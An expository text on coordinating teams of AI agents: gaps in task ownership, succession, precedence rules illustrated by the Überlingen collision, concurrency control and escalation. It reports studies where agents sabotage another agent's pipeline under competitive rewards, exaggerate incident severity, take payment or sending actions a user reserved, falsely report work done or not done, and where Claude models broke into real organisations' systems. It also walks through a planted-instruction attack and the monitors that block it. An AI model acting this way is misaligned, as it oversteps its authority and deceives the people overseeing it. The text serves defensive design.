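*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this problem. It compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

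Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average, but on a budget of $1,000 the program could treat only 14, half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard.

Programs built by teams usually caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from the team's results on a different task.

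To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' logs. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the code, which is often what a company wants, but no agent had been assigned to check whether the whole program was safe.

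The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of this gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
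| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious, but it did not make the agents test more.

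Several measures that seem very similar to a safety lead did not close the gap on the sepsis task. In one, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. In another, coders had to report any concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. The manager could read the code but not edit it, which may partly explain why this measure failed. Reviewers told to look for safety problems did not reliably help either.

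The model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation held up much less well on the news task, where testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. The researchers compared a named lead with shared responsibility by measuring the finished programs directly, so that comparison does not depend on the log reading.

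Teams can also drop work when agents avoid hard tasks, as Cursor's agents did. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model may put less effort into its reasoning merely because it expects others to be involved. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated the bystander experiment with simulated people and found that they helped less in larger groups. Those simulated people were designed to imitate human psychology, so the result is weak evidence about agents that repair servers.

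### Acting on an unreliable link

An agent that clearly owns a task may still lose contact with the other agents. The two generals problem shows why no exchange of messages fully solves this. Two generals on opposite sides of a valley will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but cannot attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

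No number of confirmations can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some exchange did, and take the shortest one that works. Its last message might be lost without its sender knowing, so the sender must attack either way. The other general must then also attack whether or not the message arrives. The message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. More messages can make failure unlikely but not impossible.

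Database designers face a related limit. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, that when a network splits, a system cannot keep both consistency and availability. Consistency means every part behaves as if there were one up-to-date copy of the data, and availability means every working part answers the requests it receives.

An agent that has lost contact must either stop or continue. Stopping leaves a gap if no other agent has replaced it, and continuing creates an overlap if one has. Many systems accept gaps to prevent overlaps, letting only the side with a majority continue when the network splits. If five computers keep the record of who owns what, and the network splits them three and two, the group of three can go on assigning work. If it splits them two, two and one, no group has a majority and assignment stops everywhere.

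Whether that is sensible depends on what each would cost. Let G be the cost of a gap until contact returns, O the cost of an overlap, and p the probability that someone else has taken over. Stopping costs (1 − p)G on average, and continuing costs pO. The agent should therefore continue if

p < G/(G + O)

Suppose the company's security agent, which watches for intruders, loses contact for an hour. If it keeps watching when a replacement is already doing so, the company wastes $5 of computing. If it stops and nobody else is watching, the expected damage is $500. The agent should therefore continue unless it is more than 99 per cent (500/505) sure that it has a replacement.

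Suppose another agent pays suppliers, and its next payment is $20,000. A late payment incurs a $200 fee, while a duplicate might cost the company the full $20,000. The agent should stop if the probability that it has been replaced is above 200/20,200, or about 1 per cent.

The costs depend partly on how the system is designed. If the bank rejects a second payment with the same invoice number, a duplicate costs almost nothing and the agent can safely continue. The company also partly controls the probability. If it never appoints a replacement within ten minutes, the agent knows p is zero for the first ten minutes. The agent may not know G or O, so the people who assign the task should set the rule in advance. If agents had to estimate the costs themselves, an agent and its replacement might reach different answers.

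### Keeping tasks covered

#### A named default owner

The simplest remedy is to name a default owner for anything that nobody else owns. Washington moved in this direction ten days after the attack, when it placed both services in Hawaii under the Navy. In software, the orchestrator or named person who owns any unlisted server can also own unclaimed tasks. This default owner needs permission to act across the other agents' boundaries, as the safety lead had. It also needs a way to delegate, because it will soon fall behind if it has to do every unclaimed task itself.

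#### Succession orders

The owner can also fail. Armed forces plan for this by specifying who takes command next. A company can give its agents an ordered list of successors, with the event that triggers each handover and the permissions the successor will need. The order prevents a new volunteer's dilemma among the remaining agents. If three agents on the list are each unavailable 5 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will be unavailable for about an hour a year. But if all three use one model provider whose service is down 1 per cent of the time, none will be available for at least 88 hours a year. The last entry on the list should therefore be a person or system that does not depend on that provider.

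#### Heartbeats and timeouts

Each agent can also send regular reports, called heartbeats, and if these stop for a set time, the next agent on the list takes over. A short timeout limits the gap but causes more false alarms. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. A successor that takes over after two consecutive missed heartbeats will do so wrongly nearly once a day, while one that waits for three will do so about once in four months. Real networks tend to lose several messages in a row, so false alarms would be more common than this.

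A message that reports the work itself, such as "searched the northern sector at six o'clock", is more useful than a heartbeat. Heartbeats would not have helped at Pearl Harbor, where both headquarters were running normally and in contact. If the Navy had been required to send Short such a report every morning, he would have noticed when none came. A missing report would likewise reveal an agent that is running but has stopped doing one of its jobs.

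#### Deliberate double coverage

Where overlap takes few extra resources, a company can assign two agents to the same task on purpose. If each independently misses 10 per cent of intrusions, together they miss 1 per cent. But if each becomes less careful because of the other and misses 30 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, barely better than one careful agent. Radar and air patrols could have given Hawaii double coverage, but each commander treated the other's system as a reason to do less. It may help to give each agent full responsibility, have it report separately, and not tell it about the other.

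#### Audits for unowned tasks

An audit has to start from what the company needs, such as valid certificates, recent backups and a tested payment page, because checking what each agent does will not reveal a task that none of them does. For each item, the auditor asks who owns it, whether the owner has permission to do it, and when someone last did it. The last question matters most because a task can have an owner and still not be done. Hawaii's defence plan gave long-range patrols a clear owner, but nobody was flying them. The auditor should also look for omissions in reports, such as Short's reply, which did not mention reconnaissance.

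A company can also test for gaps directly. It could let the certificate on a test copy of the payment page approach its expiry date and see which agent, if any, renews it.

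## Settling conflicting claims to act

Measures meant to prevent gaps in coverage make overlaps more likely. If a successor starts a task while the original owner is still doing it, both agents have a reasonable claim to act. Agents with different duties can also conflict. Suppose the deployment agent needs the payment server running to finish a release, while the security agent tries to disconnect it because of a suspected intrusion. The company can decide beforehand which agent takes priority, or it can let both act and resolve the conflict afterwards.

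### Rules of precedence

| Rule | Who prevails on the payment server | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Always the security agent | It interrupts every release, even on weak evidence |
| Precedence of the supported party | The deployment agent during a release, the security agent during an intrusion | The agents disagree about whether there is an intrusion |
| First claim | Whichever agent claimed the server first | The faster agent wins, even if the other has the greater need |
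| Arbitration by a superior | Whichever agent the orchestrator chooses | The orchestrator is slow, out of contact or misinformed |
| Negotiation | Whichever agent they agree on | They agree too late, or one breaks the agreement |
| Right to stop | Whichever agent wants to halt | One mistaken or hostile agent blocks all work |

A fixed ranking is quick because the agents don't have to communicate, but they all need to know the same ranking. The second rule, borrowed from supported and supporting commanders, lets precedence change with the situation, so somebody has to announce each change. The first-claim rule, which a lock enforces, encourages hoarding, since an agent that claims ten files to be safe can hold up another that needs one of them for only a minute. A superior can weigh each case on its merits, but the answer has to arrive in time, and Halsey and Kinkaid's nearest common superiors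 were in Washington.

Under a right to stop, an action needs authorization to start, but anyone can halt it. A US artillery battery needs an order to start a fire mission, but anyone who sees a danger may call "check firing", and the crews stop at once. An unnecessary halt usually delays the mission by a few minutes, which is a small loss compared with the deaths an unnecessary shell can cause.

Telling agents to stop works only where stopping is safe. An artillery battery that stops firing may leave troops without support in the middle of an attack. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a database change halted halfway can leave the database unusable. For a database change, a company could define a stop as finishing the current step and starting no others.

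A right to call a halt is also easy to abuse when everyone holds it. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and in the eighteenth century foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. Agents can cause similar disruption by mistake. If each of 50 agents wrongly calls a halt once in 1,000 hours, there will be a false halt every 20 hours on average.

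A halt would do less damage if it covered only the disputed action and lapsed after ten minutes unless a supervisor confirmed it. The agent that called the halt should not be able to take over the server while it lasts, or it could use halts to win disputes. If an agent keeps calling false halts, the company can withdraw its right to stop others but still let it report dangers to a supervisor.

### The Überlingen collision

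On 1 July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller and the other obeyed an onboard computer. All 71 people on board died. The most detailed account is the official report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

The passenger jet, a Russian Tupolev 154, and the cargo jet, a Boeing 757, were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. Two controllers in Zurich were on duty and responsible for the area. One had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The other was working at two screens, and ongoing maintenance had disabled the visual alarm for converging aircraft. A late arrival at a nearby airport took up most of his attention.

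Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that TCAS queries nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be at their closest point. At this height, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their orders so that the aircraft move apart.

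Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews. Seven seconds later, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Its crew were just starting to descend when TCAS ordered them to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on this flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back for a moment but resumed the descent after the controller repeated his instruction.

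The Zurich controller saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned to his other screen. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order. The controller missed the message because another aircraft was calling at the same time. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an alarm about the two jets and telephoned Zurich three times without getting an answer. The main telephone system had come back on less than a minute before the collision, and probably nobody had told the Zurich controller.

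Either authority, the controller or TCAS, could have prevented the collision alone. The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. The FAA writes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS.

Each crew did what its airline had trained it to do. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator used an American circular that told pilots to follow TCAS. International operating procedures let pilots use their best judgement and did not cover what to do when a controller contradicted TCAS. The BFU found a clear note about pilots who manoeuvre against an advisory, but it was in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

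TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two jets never met this condition because they stayed too close in height as they descended. A version published in 2008 allowed more reversals in such cases.

The same contradiction between a controller and TCAS had almost caused a collision in Japan 17 months before Überlingen. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending when TCAS told them to climb, while a DC-10 descended on a TCAS order. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board. Japan recommended that pilots always follow TCAS a few weeks after Überlingen.

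### The priority rule adopted afterwards

In March 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopted clearer rules, effective that November, that told pilots to follow resolution advisories and never manoeuvre against them. The current British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless this would endanger the aircraft.

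Priority switches at a definite event. According to *ACAS Bulletin 22* from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, and must obey TCAS from then on.

There are good reasons to give the computer's instructions priority over the human's. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when normal separation has failed, and it gives compatible instructions to both aircraft, whereas the Zurich controller instructed only one. His radar picture also updated every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

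Some pilots have broken the rule by ignoring controllers after only a traffic advisory, according to *ACAS Bulletin 22*. David Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a Boeing 767 pilot who made the opposite error, following a controller's instruction to climb when the TCAS advisory was to descend. The aircraft missed an Airbus by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. *SIB 2013-11R1*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warned that crews might still read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft.

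The rule also depends on the controller knowing that priority has switched. Controllers are supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a resolution advisory, but at Überlingen the report came 23 seconds after the advisory and the controller missed it. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* reports that simulations in 2014 showed that sending advisories straight to controllers' screens was feasible, but did not establish the best procedure. Similarly, if the security agent can override the orchestrator, the software should automatically notify the orchestrator and block its conflicting orders.

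### Acting first and repairing afterwards

Optimistic control lets each agent work without a lock, then checks before saving whether anything the agent relied on has changed. If so, the agent has to start again. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that AI agents are difficult for both locking and optimistic control, because they may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it. A lock can block the other agents for that time, and a failed check wastes the computing done during it.

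Without any check for conflicting writes, work can disappear unnoticed. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to one shared record in which each new version replaced the last. Agents silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials.

Khan's system, S-Bus, logs what each agent reads and rejects the agent's edits if any of that material has since changed. Suppose one agent writes a script for a PostgreSQL database while another switches the project to SQLite, a different database program. The script is in its own file, so it overwrites nothing, but S-Bus still rejects it because the agent that wrote it had read the old description. In a stress test of S-Bus and two established databases, the systems rejected 427,308 conflicting edits and corrupted no records. In one test, however, S-Bus could directly log only 26 per cent of what agents used at each step. Much of the rest was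 already in their working memory.

Keeping every agent's changes can make the result worse. When four agents edited the same text under S-Bus, all 90 results contradicted themselves, compared with 77 of 90 when new versions replaced old ones. In one of the S-Bus results, an agent set the share of equities in an investment plan at 65 per cent and another changed it to 60. Both counts are rough, because GPT-4o-mini, the model that judged the results, was small and old, and Khan had not compared its judgements with those of people. But a check for outdated information can't determine which share of equities is right.

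Merging has similar limits. Khan asked the same model to merge each of 45 pairs of conflicting edits twice. In two-thirds of cases, the two merged versions had a word overlap below 60 per cent, though different words can have the same meaning. Ordinary merging tools compare lines of text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent renames a function while another writes a new file that uses the old name. The edits are in different files, so a merging tool detects no conflict, but the program breaks.

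#### CoAgent

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agents' own judgement to avoid most of the repeated work. The system aims for the same result the agents would have produced by working one after another.

1. Before they start, the system ranks one agent first and the other second.
2. The first agent never sees the second agent's changes. The second agent sees the first agent's changes as they arrive.
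3. Changes take effect immediately. If both agents change the same thing in the wrong order, the system undoes the second agent's change and restores the right order.
4. If the first agent changes something that the second has already read, the system notifies the second agent. It decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected work.

Notices go in one direction because the agents could otherwise correct each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. The first agent has to set x to half of y, and the second has to set y to half of x. If each reacted to the other, they would keep halving the numbers. Under CoAgent, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y. The second learns that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops.

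Lyu and colleagues tested this on a group of services, three of which were running faulty software. The first agent had to find and repair them. The second had to make a trial copy of one service, and the copy would later receive a small share of customer traffic. The second agent copied the service before the repair, and the first had listed the services before the copy existed. Without coordination, both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty software.

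The table shows that test and the average speed over ten such pairs of tasks.

| Method | Time in the test | Copy correct | Average speed compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 seconds | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control with restarts | 63.7 seconds | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes | 1.4 |

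Locks were slow because each agent held something the other needed, so the system had to cancel one agent's work. With ordinary optimistic control, the second agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, while with CoAgent it changed a single setting instead.

Across the ten pairs, uncoordinated agents got the right result in 13 per cent of trials. CoAgent did about 5 per cent worse than taking turns, because in five of 100 trials the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered. It used 15 per cent more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) than taking turns, while restarts used 83 per cent more. The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so the results do not show how much CoAgent would help in ordinary work or with dozens of agents.

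CoAgent also needs every tool to declare what it reads and changes. On a system that offered only a command line, a separate agent wrote these tools when the others needed them. It wrote 25 tools over 71 tasks, including 12 that made changes, all with a working undo. Agents solved 63 tasks with these tools and 45 using the command line directly. The researchers attribute the difference to the tools acting as a checklist of what to inspect. The result therefore provides little evidence about conflicts, but it suggests that the declarations need not slow agents down.

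### Actions that nobody can repair

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one. CoAgent prepares it in advance, since a deleted database can be restored only from a saved copy. The system keeps the copy until the agent's work becomes final.

Some actions can't be reversed this way. Lyu and colleagues give the examples of emailing an outsider and making a payment, which CoAgent delays until every agent ranked earlier has finished. Publishing a password and firing a missile can't be reversed either. A refund returns a customer's money, but it doesn't undo a rent payment the customer missed in the meantime.

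Reversible actions can also do lasting harm before they are repaired. CoAgent guarantees the right result only after all agents have finished. In the test, 6.4 seconds passed between the first agent's repair of the service and the second agent's correction of the copy. If the copy had already been serving customers, some would have used the faulty software. A company should therefore settle who has authority before any action that is irreversible or immediately affects outsiders, and use optimistic control only for the rest.

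### Whether agents can settle conflicts by talking

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents could coordinate through messages alone. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's instructions or code. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

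Pairs of coding agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Early planning seemed to reduce conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29 per cent of runs had conflicting edits, compared with 52 per cent of other runs.

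The researchers read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but worked as if it had not. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. The other 26 per cent were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. In a small test, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

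The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs, because the single agent could read both sets of instructions. The paired agents also had no way to check each other's claims. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange information a partner can verify, such as the exact inputs and outputs of a function.

Developers have since replaced both leading models, so the 25 per cent figure does not describe current agents. Later results on different tasks are mixed. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, teamwork hurt Mythos Preview much more on some tasks than on others. In the CoAgent tests, a cheap DeepSeek model usually judged correctly whether a change affected its work. But that question is much narrower than who should do what, and the software had already decided which agent came first. For now, it seems safer to ask agents to assess specific changes than to let them negotiate authority.

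### Escalation to a human

If the rules don't settle a dispute, the agents can ask a person to decide. That person may not have been following the agents' work, so the request has to contain everything needed for a decision.

| What the request contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The disputed action | Disconnect payment server 2 |
| Each agent's claim | Security: 40 failed logins in a minute. Deployment: assigned to finish the release by three o'clock |
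| What has already happened | Three of five servers updated; new logins to server 2 blocked |
| What nobody has confirmed | Whether the release itself caused the failed logins |
| The choices, and what each would make irreversible | Disconnecting loses some sales. Staying connected could expose customer records |
| The deadline and what happens after it | At 2:25 the security agent disconnects the server |

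Each agent should state its own case, because an orchestrator that summarised both could repeat one agent's mistake. The request should list any orders the agents have already received from elsewhere. The Zurich controller repeated his instruction without knowing that TCAS had contradicted it. The answer has to reach both agents, and each should confirm it before either acts.

While the agents wait, neither should be able to change the server on its own. The orchestrator can take over the claim under a new fencing token, so that the server rejects changes from both agents. It then keeps the server in an interim state the company chose in advance. A disputed document can stay frozen, but a payment server has customers, so it might keep processing payments while accepting no new software or administrator logins.

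The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the same agent always wins when the deadline passes, that agent has a reason to let the time run out, so the outcome should depend on which mistake would be easier to reverse. In the example, the company can reconnect a server in minutes but can't recover stolen records.

Some conflicts leave no time to ask anyone for a decision. At Überlingen, the crews had 36 seconds between the contradictory orders and the collision, so only a rule they already knew could have helped. When there is time to ask, the request needs a second channel and a second person who can decide. In the Überlingen case, the Karlsruhe controller's warnings all went to one man, on a telephone he probably thought was out of order.

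## Whether AI agents stay within their assignment

Deciding which agent may act helps only if the other agent holds back, and in many systems nothing would stop it from going ahead. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test with reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins by Claude models at three other organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In one incident, Claude had assumed that a real company was a permitted target partly because it could reach the company's systems.

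### Acting on another agent's work

Each agent in Kanchi's experiments had a written record of which resources were its own, whereas the Claude models had no list of permitted targets. Two agents running the same model each had to finish a software release by round 12 of a simulation. Each owned one pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test and publish a program, and both pipelines used the same pool of machines. The account settings let either agent cancel or restart any job. One agent started behind and could set the other back only by acting on the other's pipeline, which Kanchi calls a crossing. A program detected crossings by comparing the logs with the assignment record, so no model had to judge them.

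Kanchi varied three things while keeping the tools, permissions and task the same. The reward depended either on an agent's own result or on how it compared with the other agent's. The list of actions shown to the agent either included or omitted actions on the other pipeline. The prompt either stated what such an action would achieve or did not. This gave eight conditions, and three models each played 52 episodes in each condition.

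In the fully competitive version, an agent with result S scored 50 + (S − T)/2, where T was the other agent's result. An agent heading for a result of 0 while the other headed for 100 would therefore score 0. If it cancelled one of the other agent's jobs, both results would be 0 and it would score 50. The table shows the number of episodes with a crossing.

| Reward | Action on the other pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
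|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every condition, the agents had a tool for acting on the other pipeline, so permission alone was not enough to produce a crossing. Under competition, stating the payoff significantly increased crossings for all three models. Competition without a stated payoff had a clear effect only on Sonnet. In 88 per cent of crossings in the release pipeline, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent.

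These agents had little to lose by going outside their assignment. In Kanchi's simulation, the agent that started behind could have finished by round 10 but never did in 1,247 episodes, so sabotage may have looked like its only chance to score. An agent might also assume that the designers allowed any action on its list, whatever its assignment said. Kanchi advises companies not to show agents the payoff alongside actions on one another's resources, and not to reward agents for beating each other.

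A smaller test, with a queue of security incidents and ten episodes per condition, gave similar results. Kanchi writes that no model crossed in this test when the action was unlisted, but the results include one such crossing by GLM-5. Leaving an action off the list seems to reduce the risk without removing it.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of their 100 episodes, though some of those episodes were in conditions where other models rarely crossed either. When the incident queue listed the action with its effect, neither newer model crossed in its ten episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine. Zero crossings in ten episodes is still compatible with a true crossing rate of up to about 26 per cent. Opus 5.5 may also have held back because it suspected a test.

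About 88 per cent of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28 per cent mentioned whose work it was. An agent that holds back only when it expects harm may still interfere with another agent's work when it thinks it is helping. The deployment agent in the payment server example restarted a machine that another agent had stopped, and it had no reason to think this would hurt anyone.

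### What a reference monitor can stop

A reference monitor is a program outside the agent that checks every action the agent proposes and blocks any that break the rules. It looks up who is asking and which resource the action would change. It works only if every route to the resource passes through it and the agents cannot change its rules. Santos-Grueiro's check against stale authority is a reference monitor.

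In Kanchi's test, two agents each had a security incident to resolve by a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which gave access to extra help, and the schedule left enough time for both. An agent could delay the other by lowering the severity of the other's incident or removing it from the queue. One defence was a monitor that blocked any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. A second used a smaller language model to judge each action in advance.

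Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. DeepSeek crossed in 24, and the other agent missed its deadline in 14. GLM-5 crossed in three but caused no missed deadlines. Both defences stopped every crossing, though the monitor was bound to, because it refused exactly what Kanchi counted as a crossing. Missed deadlines are a more informative measure, and they fell to zero with the monitor and one with the judge. The judge blocked no legitimate actions in this test, but each check took about 0.8 seconds.

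The remaining missed deadline came from an action that the rules allowed. The slot went to the most severe incident, so an agent could displace the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Neither defence could prevent this, since each agent was entitled to set that severity. Kanchi found only a few such misreports, but they might become more common if agents had no other way to get ahead.

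The deployment agent could similarly gain priority by marking every release as urgent. A monitor that checks only which agent owns what cannot detect false reports. The company would need to check any claim that gives an agent priority against a second source, such as a program that sets an incident's severity from the number of failed logins.

### Limits that get lost between agents

Kanchi's agents each received their assignment directly. In larger teams, an orchestrator passes on the user's instructions, and a limit may not reach the agent that does the work. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 simulated office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task combined required work with reserved actions, which the user wanted to approve first. For example, a user might ask the agents to prepare a batch of supplier payments but pay nothing until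 the user had checked the batch and agreed. The agents had tools for both preparing and making the payments. Nobody attacked them or planted misleading instructions.

The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight peers, and to hierarchies with one to three levels of supervisors. The table shows averages for five models, leaving out teams with specialised roles.

| Arrangement | Number of agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action |
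|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Small peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Large peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Hierarchies finished more of the work but overstepped far more often. Adding a third level raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point but raised the rate of reserved actions by 8 points.

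Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to how supervisors restate the task. In one run, a user asked for a child's immunisation record to be prepared for a school but not sent until a nurse had reviewed it. The lead agent passed this limit to two supervisors. One forwarded an empty message to its workers, who inferred the goal from other information and sent the record twice. The other supervisor's branch stopped at a draft. The lead agent then told the user that nothing had been sent.

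A language model read the logs and traced 88 per cent of the lost or weakened limits it could locate to the first handoff. But lost limits do not seem to explain most of the unauthorised actions. With three levels of supervisors, teams running Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the log reader found a lost limit in only 1.3 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. Unless the log reader missed most of the losses, many agents received the limit and acted anyway. In a check against human labels, the log reader caught 83 per cent of losses.

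More activity may be part of the explanation. Teams with three levels made about 69 tool calls per task, compared with 15 for teams with one level, so they had more chances to overstep. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of depth from that of more handoffs and tool calls.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its teams lost the limit in about 45 per cent of runs but took reserved actions in only 0.6 per cent of tasks, apparently because the workers were cautious without being told to be. When Sol led workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent when every agent ran Sol and about 9 per cent when every agent ran Nano. Companies have a financial reason to use such mixed teams, and testing either model alone would not have revealed the risk.

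The researchers then added a monitor that compared every action with the user's original request. An agent outside the team turned that request into a rule for each tool. The monitor reduced the share of tasks with a reserved action from 12.5 to 2.0 per cent in the mixed teams, including peer networks. It lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points across all models. Most of the remaining reserved actions went through because the test automatically approved every confirmation request. When the researchers replayed the logs with every confirmation request refused, the share of tasks with a reserved action was at most 0.1 per cent.

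### Authority that can only shrink

Xu and colleagues also tried having each agent pass the rules down with the task. An agent could tighten the rules but never loosen them. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor around the same principle, which computer security researchers call attenuation. Each agent holds a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may use (L), the operations it may perform (O), the destinations it may send data to (S) and how many further times the task may be delegated (d). An agent can give another agent a new grant only if

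L_new ⊆ L_old, O_new ⊆ O_old, S_new ⊆ S_old and d_new < d_old

and the new purpose falls within the old one. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator may read and edit text, send it to the user or to internal systems, and delegate. It gives a formatting agent a grant to edit the text and send it only to the user. Someone has hidden a sentence in the contract telling the reader to send the contract's main clauses to an outside address. If the formatting agent tries to do this, the monitor blocks the message because the agent's grant does not include that address. The agent also cannot get around the block by creating a helper with wider authority. If the user cancels the task, the monitor cancels the orchestrator's grant and every grant that came from it.

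In tests with planted instructions like this one, two small open models tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor stopped every attempt. In a longer test with several exchanges, information leaked in 9 of 45 attacked workflows, compared with 38 without the monitor. All nine leaks occurred in a code review task, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. The monitor checks the data's destination and label, not the text, so it could not distinguish a useful comment from a secret.

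The first grant also has to be narrow enough, because shrinking authority at each later step cannot correct a grant that starts too broad. When the first grant included one unnecessary outside address, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

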